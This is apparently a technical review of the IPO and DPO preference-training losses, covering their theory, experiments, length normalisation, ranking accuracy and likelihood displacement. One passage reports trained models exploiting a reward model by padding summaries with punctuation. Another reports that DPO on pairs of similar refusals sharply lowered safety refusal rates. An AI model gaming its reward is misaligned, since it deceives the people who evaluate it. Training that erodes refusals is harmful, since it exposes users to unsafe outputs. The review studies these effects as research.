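Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that if μ and π_ref give positive probability to exactly the same responses, the optimal policy is the only local or global minimum of the IPO loss among policies that also cover exactly those responses.

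The proof uses a tabular policy, a softmax with one free logit s(y) for each complete response. The margin is linear in these logits, so the loss is quadratic, and its quadratic part is an average of (s(y) − s(y′))² over pairs from μ. This part increases in every direction except the one that adds the same number to all logits, which does not change the softmax probabilities. A neural network's logits cannot all be set independently, so the theorem does not extend to its weights.

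The condition on coverage matters even for a tabular policy. In one counterexample, π_ref is uniform over three responses, but μ draws only the first two. The loss then determines only the ratio of π(y_1) to π(y_2). Any probability for y_3 below 1 gives the same minimum, as long as the other two share the rest in the right ratio. DPO has the same gap in coverage.

### The bandit experiments

The experiments in the IPO paper used bandits, problems in which the learner makes a single choice from a short list, with no prompt and no text. In the first two experiments, the policy was a softmax over three actions with one logit each. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained it for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine comparisons drawn with replacement. They repeated every setting with ten random seeds, and the results hardly varied.

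The first dataset contained three comparisons, in which a beat b, b beat c and a beat c. DPO converged to choosing a every time, whatever the penalty weight. IPO stayed closer to the uniform reference as τ increased. Against a uniform opponent, the win rates of a, b and c are 5/6, 1/2 and 1/6. From these win rates, the closed form gives probabilities of 96%, 3% and 0.1% at τ = 0.1, and 45%, 32% and 23% at τ = 1.

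The second experiment was meant to show the reverse problem, an action that never wins. The researchers expect this to be more common in real data, because many responses appear only once in a small dataset. They report that DPO drove the probability of such an action to zero for every penalty weight, while IPO kept it closer to the reference as τ increased. The argument is sound, but the dataset printed in the paper cannot produce this result. It has one win for a over b and one for b over a, so c is never compared, and neither the DPO nor the IPO loss has a gradient for c's logit. The experiment must have used other data, presumably including a comparison that c lost.

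For the third experiment, the researchers specified the preference probabilities among four actions:

| | against y_1 | against y_2 | against y_3 | against y_4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| y_1 wins | 0.50 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| y_2 wins | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| y_3 wins | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| y_4 wins | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The first three actions form a cycle, and y_4 beats each of them 75% of the time. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues report that at τ = 0.1, IPO chose y_4 and DPO chose y_1. They attribute this difference to y_1's near-certain win over y_2.

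This explanation does not hold if all pairs are equally frequent. At the minimum of the DPO loss, the predicted number of wins for each action equals the observed number, so the action with the most wins ranks first. If each action is compared once with every other action, y_4 wins 2.25 times on average and y_1 wins 1.49 times. The fitted reward of y_4 is higher by about 0.85, and at β = 0.1 DPO should choose y_4 more than 99.9% of the time. The reported preference for y_1 therefore depends on something else, such as unequal sampling or incomplete optimisation, and is weak evidence that DPO itself prefers the wrong action.

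Of the three experiments, the first supports the central claim most clearly, since it agrees with the mathematics. None of them involves a language model, and the paper leaves testing on one to later work.

### Finite targets within DPO

Other methods can also avoid an infinite margin. Argilla's *RLHF and alternatives* (2024) reports that Eric Mitchell, a co-inventor of DPO, answered the IPO paper with a one-page note that defended DPO and proposed changes to its regularisation.

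One available modification is label smoothing, which treats each label as wrong with a small probability ε. The September 2025 edition of Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer*, the manual for part of the training library TRL, lists it as conservative DPO, with ε between 0 and 0.5. The loss for one pair becomes

−(1 − ε) log σ(βh) − ε log σ(−βh).

This is the expected DPO loss for a pair on which a share 1 − ε of labellers prefers y_w. Its minimum is at h = log((1 − ε)/ε)/β, which is 22 for ε = 0.1 and β = 0.1. With label smoothing, a larger β brings the policy closer to the reference even if all labels agree. Smoothing keeps the Bradley–Terry model and makes the optimum finite, but it adds a second parameter to choose. To reach IPO's target of 5 at β = 0.1, ε would have to be 0.38.

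### Does IPO need a preference model?

*Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* calls IPO "preference model free" because its derivation does not use the Bradley–Terry model. The label is correct for the derivation, which allows any preference probabilities, including cyclic ones. But IPO still reduces each response to a single score, its win rate against responses drawn from μ, so the score depends on μ. *Explicit Preference Optimization* draws the comparison responses from π_ref instead, which is the special case where the reference policy also produced the data.

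IPO's ranking of responses can depend on which opponents μ samples, even when people's preferences stay the same. Suppose that 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 95% prefer B to C. If μ is uniform, the win rate is 57% for A and 62% for B, because B gains more from its comparisons with C. With a uniform reference policy, IPO then makes B the most likely response, even though most people prefer A to each of the others. If μ instead draws A and B 45% of the time each and C 10%, the win rates are 56% for A and 50% for B, so A comes first. The order changes when C makes up 22% of the sampled responses.

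Chen and colleagues prove that for every fixed sampling distribution μ, there are preferences under which IPO fails to rank first a response that beats all others by majority. They also show that whenever such a response exists, some μ makes IPO rank it first. The distributions in their proof favour the better responses. They consider this realistic because people and well-trained models tend to produce good responses more often than a uniform sampler does. Choosing such a μ deliberately would require estimating the preferences before collecting the training data.

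The full ranking is easier to get wrong than first place. For any number of responses above two, Chen and colleagues construct acyclic preferences where the best response can rank anywhere except last, depending on μ. For some preferences of this kind, no μ that covers all responses gives the correct order.

IPO preserves the order for every μ if preferences are strongly transitive. That is, when i ranks above j and j above k, people prefer i to k at least as often as they prefer i to j and at least as often as they prefer j to k. The example violates this condition because only 60% prefer A to C, while 95% prefer B to C. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy it. IPO therefore doesn't need preferences to follow the exact Bradley–Terry formula, but guaranteeing the ranking still requires an assumption about how the preferences between different pairs are related.

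Even when the Bradley–Terry model holds, μ affects the size of the IPO margins. Let A, B and C have rewards 2, 1 and 0, with β = τ = 0.1. The IPO margin between A and B is 1.7 if 80% of the sampled responses are C, 2.0 under uniform sampling and 2.2 if only 10% are C. The DPO margin is 10 in all three cases, because an unrestricted policy can match every preference probability, however often each pair occurs. When the Bradley–Terry model fails, DPO's result depends on μ too. In the previous example, DPO would also put B first under uniform sampling.

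Chen and colleagues give a general condition under which sampling more of the better responses widens the gap between two of them. The condition holds, for instance, among a few good, clearly separated responses that compete with a long tail of much worse ones. The policy then concentrates more on the top responses. Such effects can accumulate if the trained model generates the responses for another round of training, or if μ changes during training, as in the online version of IPO developed in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*.

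### A bound on log-ratios, not on the KL divergence

The IPO objective contains the KL divergence from π_ref, but the loss on a dataset contains only margins. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that the loss keeps the ratio π(y_w)/π(y_l) close to its reference value without keeping either probability close to its own. For example, the margin is 5 if the log-ratios log(π/π_ref) of the preferred and rejected responses are +2 and −3, and also if they are −20 and −25. At τ = 0.1 the loss is zero in both cases, but in the second the preferred response is about 500 million times less likely than under π_ref.

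This freedom would disappear with unlimited comparisons among all responses, because the margins and the requirement that probabilities sum to one would together determine every ratio. With only two responses per prompt, probability can move to responses outside the dataset, as it can in DPO. For a finite dataset, IPO regularises only the margins between the compared responses towards those of π_ref, although Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues write that it always regularises its solution towards π_ref.

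### Summed and averaged log-probabilities

A practical ambiguity concerns the length of responses. The derivation uses summed log-probabilities, but some software divides each sum by the number of tokens, so that the margin becomes

h_avg = (1/|y_w|) log[π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w)] − (1/|y_l|) log[π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l)].

According to Hugging Face's September 2025 manual, TRL averages log-likelihoods in IPO "as per the paper", whereas it sums them in DPO. *Averaging log-likelihoods in direct alignment* (Grinsztajn, Flet-Berliac and colleagues, 2024), which Gheshlaghi Azar co-authored, contradicts this, stating that the IPO paper did not discuss averaging and that the software introduced it. By August 2026, the IPO entry in Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* no longer mentioned averaging, and the manual listed a separate length-normalised version of DPO.

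If both responses have n tokens, then h_avg = h/n, and averaging only changes the meaning of the penalty weight. A target of 5 for the average margin corresponds to 5n for the sum, or 500 for responses of 100 tokens. Keeping the original target for the sum requires a τ n times as large. The same conversion applies to β in DPO.

When the two responses differ in length, averaging the log-ratios over tokens can change the sign of the margin. For example, if y_w has 200 tokens and a summed log-ratio of −10, while y_l has 80 tokens and a summed log-ratio of −8, the summed margin is −2. The per-token averages are −0.05 for y_w and −0.10 for y_l, so the averaged margin is +0.05.

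Grinsztajn and colleagues show that averaging can also be derived. They first replace the reference probability of each response with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, rescaled to sum to one across responses. They then find the optimal policy for this new reference and reverse the replacement. The normalising constants cancel, as in DPO, and the resulting loss contains h_avg in place of h. The optimum differs from the original because the reward now determines the average change per token, so a longer response can change more in total.

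Grinsztajn and colleagues compared the versions by training Llama 2 7B to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and IPO with sums and with averages. A reward model ranked the training pairs and scored the generated summaries. With sums, the best penalty weights were 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO. With averages, they were 3 and 0.3, which is 30 times larger, although the paper's main text gives the factor as ten. A factor of 30 is close to what the conversion predicts for summaries of roughly 40 to 60 tokens, given the coarse grid of values they tried.

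With averaging, the reward rose more slowly, reached a higher peak and then settled near that of the summed versions. During the first one and a half epochs, the averaged versions earned higher rewards for summaries of the same length. Later, all four versions began to exploit the reward model, and the averaged ones did so more, with summaries that ended in long runs of punctuation. The experiment shows that a value of τ from one implementation can be badly wrong in another. It does not settle which version is better, because it covers only one model and one task and used no human judges.

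## What a low loss leaves open: the ranking and the probability of each response

The DPO and IPO losses depend on the policy only through the margin h, which measures change relative to the reference policy. A low loss therefore does not determine which of the two responses is more likely under the trained model, or how likely either is.

Suppose the reference policy gives y_l a log-probability 8 nats (natural-log units) higher than y_w. At τ = 0.1, IPO's target is h = 5. When the loss reaches zero, the trained policy still gives y_l a log-probability 3 nats higher, so y_l is about 20 times as likely as y_w.

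A low loss also doesn't determine how probable each response is. The previous section showed this for IPO, and it is true of DPO too. In the running example, where the reference log-probabilities are −40 and −42, a policy that assigns −50 and −57 has the same margin of 5, and so the same loss, as the one that assigns −38 and −45.

### When the reference policy has the order wrong

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* measures ranking accuracy, the share of pairs for which the model gives y_w at least as much probability as y_l. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with h > 0. The pair with the 8-nat gap is correct under reward accuracy but wrong under ranking accuracy.

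Let c be the lead of y_l under the reference policy, log π_ref(y_l) − log π_ref(y_w). The trained policy ranks the pair correctly exactly when h ≥ c. Because the DPO loss falls as h grows, this is equivalent to a loss of at most −log σ(βc) on that pair. For IPO, zero loss means a wrong order whenever c exceeds 1/(2τ). At β = τ = 0.1 the two conditions look like this:

| Lead c of y_l under the reference | DPO loss needed for the right order | Order at zero IPO loss |
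|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | y_w ahead by 5 |
| 3 | 0.554 | y_w ahead by 2 |
| 8 | 0.371 | y_l ahead by 3 |
| 20 | 0.127 | y_l ahead by 15 |
| 50 | 0.007 | y_l ahead by 45 |

With one-sided labels, DPO keeps widening the margin in favour of the preferred response, and could in principle overcome any lead the reference model gives the other response. But its gradient weight shrinks as the margin grows, so progress slows. IPO stops widening the margin at a fixed target. To overcome a lead of 8 nats, it needs τ below 0.0625, which also weakens the penalty for every other pair. The paper mentions the alternative of setting a separate target for each pair that accounts for the reference gap.

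### Measured ranking accuracies

The researchers measured ranking accuracy on the validation set of Alpaca Farm, where four people had judged each pair. Zephyr 7B and Tulu 2 7B, two open models trained with DPO, ranked 42% of the pairs correctly. Llama 2 7B Chat and Gemma 7B IT reached 40%. Length explains part of these low figures, since people often prefer the longer response and each additional token lowers its probability. After normalising for length, the four models reached 53% to 54%. Without normalisation, DPO raised Zephyr's accuracy only from 41.5% to 42.1%, and Tulu 2's from 41.9% to 42.1%.

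The researchers compare these results with an idealised accuracy, the accuracy a policy would reach if it optimised DPO or RLHF perfectly on the true vote shares. That optimum shifts the reference gap by the DPO margin given earlier, log(p/(1 − p))/β. They computed the idealised accuracy for five values of β from 0.01 to 10. For the four models without length normalisation, its median was between 93% and 99%, more than 50 percentage points above the measured accuracy.

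The idealised figures look too high. For Zephyr, the lowest of the five was 90%. At β = 10, a unanimous vote, which the researchers treat as odds of about 1,000 to 1, shifts the gap between the two responses' log-probabilities by only 0.7 nats. For the figure to rise from about 42% to 90%, nearly half of all pairs would have to lie within 0.7 nats of a tie, which is implausible for whole responses. The idealised policy also has the advantage of being trained on the test pairs.

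The paper's training runs are better evidence. The researchers trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO on Anthropic's dialogue data, using three random seeds for each model, and tracked 1,000 of the training pairs. In the Pythia run they describe in most detail, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the wrongly ranked pairs by the time the validation loss was lowest. Until then, the loss fell mainly because the margin grew on pairs already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

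A model that ranks two responses in the wrong order can still write good text. It rarely produces either of those exact responses, and it can write good long answers even when it gives a particular short, poor answer a higher probability than a particular long, good one. The researchers do not recommend ranking accuracy as a measure of quality. They also compared it with the win rate of Pythia 2.8B, which GPT-4 judged on 500 responses to training prompts. Both measures rose together early in training. Later, ranking accuracy kept rising while the win rate fell, even though the test loss was still improving.

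### Adding a constraint on the order

Yang and colleagues regard the wrong order as a failure that training should correct. They define an "undesirable solution space" of policies that favour y_l less than the reference does but still favour it. For Llama 3 8B Instruct on a version of UltraFeedback, they estimate that at β = 0.1 the RLHF optimum would favour y_l in 45.5% of pairs. This implies an idealised ranking accuracy of 54.5%, far below the estimates for Alpaca Farm.

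The estimate depends on the scale of the rewards. On average, the reward difference shifted the gap by 0.20 nats, while the standard deviation of the reference gaps was 47 nats. At β = 0.1, a shift of 0.20 nats corresponds to a reward difference of 0.02 and a preference probability of only 50.5%. If the reward difference were 1 for every pair, the shift would be 10 nats. Assuming the gaps follow a normal distribution, the optimum would still favour y_l in roughly 37% of pairs.

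Yang and colleagues propose constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a reward for the right order to the RLHF objective, namely γ times the average of log π(y_w) − log π(y_l) over the dataset. After an approximation, the loss for a pair becomes

−log σ(βh − m), where m = γ(1/π_ref(y_w) + 1/π_ref(y_l)).

The offset m demands a larger margin than DPO does. The researchers prove that a large enough γ ranks every training pair correctly at the optimum. But taken literally, the formula is unusable for whole responses. With reference log-probabilities of −40 and −42 and their setting of γ = 0.25, m is about 5 × 10¹⁷. Every pair would then keep a gradient weight of 1, and the loss would lose the weighting that separates DPO from unlikelihood training. The experiments presumably used rescaled probabilities, and one theorem in the paper replaces the sum of reciprocals with 2.

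In the main experiment, Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct and tested it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two benchmarks in which another language model judges the answers. CPO's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 20.4% for IPO. On Arena-Hard, the figures were 32.6% for CPO, 28.9% for DPO and 26.9% for IPO.

The researchers also deliberately made the reference policy worse by fine-tuning it on the rejected responses from 20%, 30% or 40% of the data, then trained on the rest. On AlpacaEval 2, CPO scored 27.6%, 27.4% and 24.3%, and DPO scored 17.2%, 15.5% and 16.0%. CPO did better than DPO with each worse reference, but the results don't show how much the worse reference harmed DPO. The tests used a newer judge, GPT-4.1, and the paper gives no DPO score from that judge with the original reference.

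Another comparison weakens the explanation based on order. Replacing negative reference gaps in the DPO loss with zero stops the loss from rewarding a policy merely for being less wrong than the reference. DPO with this change scored 23.9%, while CPO scored 34.0% with the same judge and the original reference. Much of CPO's advantage therefore seems to come from something other than removing the negative targets.

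### How the preferred response loses probability

Likelihood displacement is a fall in the probability of preferred responses while the loss improves. Razin, Malladi and colleagues named the effect in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024), after several other groups had noticed it. It can happen even when the model ranks the responses correctly. In their experiments, the preferred response often remained more likely than the dispreferred one while both became less likely.

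To find the cause, they reduced the problem to one prompt and two responses of a single token each. The prompts came from Persona, a dataset of statements with which the model has to agree or disagree. After a short round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, the researchers trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this for ten prompts. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over the ten runs:

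| Model | Preferred over dispreferred | Probability of preferred token | Among the tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | yes (lower case) |

The last row is benign because the answer keeps its meaning. Razin and colleagues call the other cases catastrophic because probability moved to tokens with a different or opposite meaning. This happened mostly when the two responses in the pair had nearly the same meaning.

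Their explanation starts from the last step of a language model. The network turns the prompt into a list of numbers, the hidden embedding, and each token's logit is the inner product of this embedding with that token's vector. Training on a pair moves the hidden embedding along the preferred token's vector minus the dispreferred token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels, and the remaining direction may have little to do with the preferred token.

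In a one-dimensional example, let the vectors for "No", "Never" and "Yes" be the numbers 2, 3 and −2. The number for "No" is 1 less than the number for "Never", so training to prefer "No" over "Never" lowers the hidden value. When it drops by 1, the three logits change by −2, −3 and +2. The margin of "No" over "Never" grows by 1, as intended, but the odds of "No" against "Yes" fall by a factor of e⁴, or about 55.

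The token vectors also change during training, which tends to raise the preferred token's probability, so displacement is not inevitable. Razin and colleagues prove that displacement cannot occur in a simpler model where the hidden embedding stays fixed and each response is one token. Ren and Sutherland (2024) had used such a model to suggest that lowering the dispreferred response's probability shifts probability to tokens that are already likely. The proof shows that this shift cannot fully explain displacement.

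For longer responses, the similarity of hidden embeddings matters as well. Let H_w and H_l be the sums of the hidden embeddings over the tokens of the two responses. The researchers define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = ⟨H_w, H_l⟩ − ‖H_w‖².

A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly, and it predicts a larger fall in the probability of the preferred response. To test this, they sorted the pairs in UltraFeedback by score, took groups of 512 pairs at five points from the lowest to the highest, and trained OLMo 1B, Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B on each group separately. For every model, ranking the groups by score gave the same order as ranking them by how much the log-probability of the preferred responses fell. In the low-scoring groups, the preferred responses became more likely. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn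 one text into the other, did not predict the effect.

Yan, Miao and colleagues (2024), in *3D-Properties*, propose another cause. They differentiate the DPO loss with respect to the probabilities and find that the slope for y_l is larger than the slope for y_w by a factor of π(y_w)/π(y_l). If y_w has a probability of 0.12 and y_l has a probability of 0.0012, the factor is 100. They argue that training therefore ends up only suppressing y_l, and that the probability of y_w falls too because the two responses share words and patterns. But the factor depends on the choice of variable, since the DPO gradient shows that the two slopes are equal in size with respect to the log-probabilities. The shared words and patterns explain more of the fall in y_w's probability, and the CHES score measures this overlap.

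### Training a model to refuse

Razin and colleagues then tested whether displacement can undo safety training. They took unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark for refusals, and had Gemma 2B IT and Llama 3 8B Instruct each generate two responses per prompt. A judge model labelled each response as a refusal or not, and a refusal was preferred over a non-refusal. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model chose the preferred response.

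Training with DPO on these pairs lowered Gemma's refusal rate on the training prompts from 80.5% to 54.8% and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates on held-out prompts fell similarly. The objective did not include helpfulness, so a compromise between helpfulness and safety does not explain the drop.

The models already refused most of the prompts, and in over 70% of the pairs both responses were refusals. Such a pair resembles "No" over "Never" because the model has to favour one refusal over another. If both become less likely, the lost probability can go to an answer that complies. Training only on pairs of two refusals also lowered the refusal rate, as did training only on pairs with no refusals.

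### The source of the pairs and the starting point

Yan and colleagues studied how the starting probabilities affect training in a small artificial model with four prompts and ten possible responses. Four responses were preferred, four were rejected, and two never appeared in the training pairs. Each of the eight responses in the pairs started with a probability of 0.12. The preferred responses gained probability early in training but later lost it, while the two unseen responses gained probability in the longer run.

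The researchers also varied the starting probabilities, using 0.12 for responses the model itself would produce and 0.02 for responses from elsewhere. They argue that a rejected response's probability takes longer to vanish when it starts higher, which delays the collapse. They use this to explain why DPO generally works better on responses sampled from the model being trained.

The refusal experiment shows a limit of that advice, because its pairs came from the models being trained and the refusal rates still collapsed. When Razin and colleagues instead used SORRY-Bench's own responses, which were written by a variety of models and labelled by people, the preferred responses became more probable and the refusal rate did not collapse. Sampling from a model that nearly always refuses will produce pairs of similar refusals, which can cause displacement.

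Rafailov and colleagues had suggested in later work that supervised fine-tuning before DPO causes the fall, because it first raises the probability of the preferred responses. However, displacement also occurred in the single-token tests when base models skipped this stage. Those tests also show that neither limited model capacity nor a large dataset is necessary for the fall, although the analysis shows that additional training pairs can make it worse.

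### When a fall is harmless

Defenders of DPO usually argue that the probability of any one response hardly matters. A prompt may have thousands of good answers, and a model can give less probability to the one in the dataset and more to others that are as good or better. Razin and colleagues accept that this displacement may often be benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a record of success.

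The mathematics of RLHF supports this defence. Suppose both responses in each pair come from π_ref, their rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the label always marks the one with the higher reward. At β = 0.5, the closed form gives

log[π*(y)/π_ref(y)] = 2r(y) − 2.

The better of two random responses has an average reward of 0.56, so its log-probability falls by 0.9 on average, while that of the worse response falls by 3.1. So even the exact optimum of RLHF makes the typical preferred response less likely. It moves probability to responses with rewards above 1, which make up 16% of what π_ref produces.

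A falling log-probability in a training log therefore doesn't prove that training has done harm. That depends on which responses gain probability, and neither loss has a term for responses outside the dataset. A fall is most likely to do harm when few answers are acceptable. In mathematics, almost any response that gains probability at the expense of a correct solution is wrong, and Razin and colleagues cite several papers in which DPO lowered scores on mathematics and reasoning benchmarks. In the refusal experiment, many different refusals would have been acceptable, but the probability still shifted to compliant responses.

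### Remedies, and whether IPO helps

One remedy adds a supervised term, −log π(y_w), to the loss, which then depends on the probability of the preferred response as well as on the margin. With a coefficient of 1, a policy that gives y_w a log-probability of −50 has a loss 12 higher than one that gives it −38, although the margin h is 5 for both. In the refusal experiment, adding this term prevented the drop in refusal rates.

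Razin and colleagues raised refusal rates more by selecting data than by adding the supervised term. They kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised CHES scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again with larger shares. They leave open whether the method would help in general instruction-following. Yan and colleagues propose weighting the gradients of the two responses separately or adding a supervised term, and describe a trade-off between preventing the collapse and learning the preferences.

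Switching from DPO to IPO does not remove displacement. The two losses push the log-probabilities in the same direction until h reaches IPO's target. Razin and colleagues' analysis covers both losses, and they report similar results for IPO in the single-token tests and in the test of the CHES score. IPO's finite target can limit displacement, but a lot of it may happen before the target is reached. In the one-dimensional example, the log-probability of "No" relative to "Yes" has already fallen by 20 nats when the margin of "No" over "Never" reaches 5.

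## Why DPO and IPO are used as baselines

Despite these weaknesses, researchers who propose a new way of training on preferences usually compare it with DPO, and often with IPO too. People need to understand a baseline well enough to learn something when a new method does better or worse, but it need not be the best method available.

### What a baseline has to provide

A useful baseline has a known objective, takes little compute to run, has few settings and comes with public code. We understand DPO's objective well enough to write down the policy that minimises its loss and the conditions under which RLHF would reach the same policy. If a new method beats DPO, researchers can ask which of those conditions failed. IPO's optimum also has a closed form, but it depends on the sampling distribution μ, which is often unknown when researchers reuse an old dataset.

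Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Unpacking DPO and PPO* that DPO takes less computing, time and engineering work than PPO. IPO takes the same resources as DPO because it computes the same margin.

DPO and IPO each have one hyperparameter, β for DPO and τ for IPO. *SimPER* (2025) counts two for SimPO, a loss that drops the reference policy and averages log-probabilities over tokens, and three for KTO, which learns from single responses marked good or bad. These counts exclude the learning rate, which also matters a great deal.

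Both losses are available in Hugging Face's TRL library. *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025) is typical in running all its baselines from TRL.

IPO is a natural baseline to run alongside DPO because it uses the same pairs and the same margin h. Only the function applied to h changes, from −log σ(βh) to (h − 1/(2τ))², so adding IPO to an experiment takes one more line of code and another set of training runs. The two functions also differ in curvature, which matters for convergence proofs. If a new method beats DPO but not IPO, its advantage may come from limiting the margin, which IPO already does. If it beats both, neither DPO's unlimited margin nor its Bradley–Terry assumption is likely to fully explain the advantage.

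Recent papers still present DPO and IPO together. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) lists both among its offline baselines. A table in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes DPO as "simple, overfit-prone" and IPO as having a regularised margin. However, the table gives IPO's target as 1, which is correct for h only at τ = 0.5.

*One Goal, Many Challenges* (2025) prints the IPO target as 1/(2β²) instead of 1/(2β), which gives 50 instead of 5 at β = 0.1. Its DPO formula divides π_θ(y_w) by itself, so the printed margin is always zero. These may be typos that aren't in the code, but anyone reproducing these baselines would need to check.

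### The experiments of 2023

DPO's reputation began with three experiments by Rafailov and colleagues. In the first, GPT-2-large continued the openings of film reviews, and a sentiment classifier supplied the true reward. The researchers varied how closely each method kept the policy to the reference, with four KL targets for PPO (3 to 12) and four values of β for DPO (0.05 to 5). Including the other methods, they did 22 training runs.

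After every 100 steps, they measured the average reward and the KL divergence from the reference policy. Plotting reward against divergence gives a frontier, the highest reward a method achieves at each divergence. DPO had the highest reward at every divergence, beating even a version of PPO that received the classifier's true reward.

PPO with the true reward was optimising exactly what the test measured, so an inaccurate reward model cannot explain why it lost. It must have lost because it optimised that objective less well. Better tuning might have helped, although the researchers had already normalised the rewards and tuned some settings.

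The second experiment used GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared each summary with one written by a person. DPO won about 61% of these comparisons and PPO 57%, both at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token. At higher temperatures PPO could fall to the level of the base model, while DPO's results changed much less. Rafailov and colleagues had not meaningfully tuned β for DPO, and they thought tuning it might improve the results.

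People also compared the two systems directly and preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. If each of the 272 respondents judged one pair, the sampling error is about six percentage points either way. When GPT-4 compared the same two systems, DPO won 54% of the time if the prompt asked which summary was better and more concise, but only 47% if the prompt left out conciseness. Rafailov and colleagues used the first prompt for their main results because they found that GPT-4 otherwise favours longer, more repetitive summaries than people do.

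They also tested the summarisers on news articles, a kind of text absent from the preference data. DPO won 36% of comparisons with the reference summaries, and PPO won 26%.

The third experiment, on the Anthropic dialogues, included no working PPO model. The researchers tried a public one but found no prompt or temperature at which it beat the untuned Pythia 2.8B, the model they had started DPO training from. They instead compared DPO with a compute-heavy procedure that sampled 128 responses and kept the one a reward model scored highest. DPO did about as well. The 2023 evidence that DPO beats PPO therefore comes from film reviews and summaries, with models of at most 6 billion parameters.

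### DPO against a better-tuned PPO

Ivison and colleagues repeated the comparison with Tülu 2 13B, an open model, on five preference datasets. DPO trained directly on each dataset, while PPO used a reward model trained on the same pairs and took its prompts from the same dataset. The researchers cut the larger datasets to 60,908 pairs and tested the results on 11 benchmarks. The scores below are averages over all categories of benchmark and, separately, over the safety benchmarks:

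| Preference data | DPO, all | PPO, all | DPO, safety | PPO, safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 | 92.0 | 92.6 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 54.7 | 55.9 | 67.3 | 79.4 |
| Anthropic dialogues | 57.8 | 57.9 | 93.4 | 92.8 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 | 93.3 | 92.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 | 91.9 | 91.8 |

PPO scored higher than DPO on every dataset, by 0.7 points on average. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Ivison and colleagues also report an average gain of 2.3 points in safety, but nearly all of it comes from Chatbot Arena. On the other four datasets, the safety scores differed by less than a point, and DPO scored higher on three of them.

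The data mattered much more than the algorithm. Across 14 datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0. Unlike DPO, PPO can use a larger reward model without changing the size of the policy. Replacing a 13B reward model with a 70B one raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 53% to 58%, but raised the overall average by only 0.6 points.

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) found a wider gap. They trained Llama 2 7B on the Anthropic dialogues and scored its responses with a reward model not used in training. The supervised model scored 0.532, DPO 0.611 and PPO 0.718. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO won 42%, DPO won 30% and the rest were ties.

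Much of that gap came from the data. PPO learns from responses that the current policy has just generated, while DPO learned from old ones. Xu and colleagues also ran DPO in rounds, generating new responses each time and labelling them with a reward model. This iterated DPO scored 0.678, closing about three fifths of the gap to PPO.

On competitive programming, DPO did worse than the supervised model even when it was trained on fresh data. Code Llama 34B generated 1,000 programs for each problem in the CodeContests benchmark, and ten that had passed the public tests were submitted. The supervised model solved 15.2% of the problems, and PPO raised this to 22.4%. Iterated DPO, which used fresh data, solved 3.2%, and ordinary DPO solved none. After one pass through the data, the DPO model produced meaningless fragments of code.

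A score of zero suggests that the model collapsed during training. The ordinary DPO run used correct and incorrect programs from the dataset, which may have been unlikely under the model, and likelihood displacement is especially dangerous when almost every alternative answer is wrong. The result is a good reason to check the model's output when applying DPO to such data, but it is less informative about how DPO would perform in a stable run.

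PPO also needed careful tuning. On introductory problems from APPS, another programming benchmark, a basic version of PPO cut the share of solved problems from 38.6% to 18.0%. Xu and colleagues normalised the advantages (estimates of how much better a response is than expected), enlarged the batches and slowly updated the reference policy towards the trained one. With all three changes, PPO solved 44.4%. So PPO can beat DPO, but without tuning it can make a model worse, which makes it an awkward baseline.

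### DPO against IPO and other offline losses

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared DPO and IPO with six other losses and tuned them all equally. For each method, they tried at least six values of β (which they also use for IPO's τ) and four learning rates between 3 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, which is at least 24 settings per method if they ran every combination.

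They did this for Llama 3.2 3B on Reddit summaries, and for Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B on UltraChat and UltraFeedback, two general collections of conversations and preferences. They used GPT-4o to judge 500 summaries, and AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard to evaluate the general models. They then repeated the general test with Mistral 7B and tested mathematical reasoning with Qwen 2.5 at 7B and 14B.

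After tuning, every method performed about as well as DPO or worse, and many advantages reported in earlier papers disappeared. Performance depended most on whether a loss compares the two responses in a pair, as DPO and IPO do through the margin. Pointwise losses, which raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's separately, tended to do worse. It mattered much less whether the score was the response's log-ratio to the reference policy or its own log-odds.

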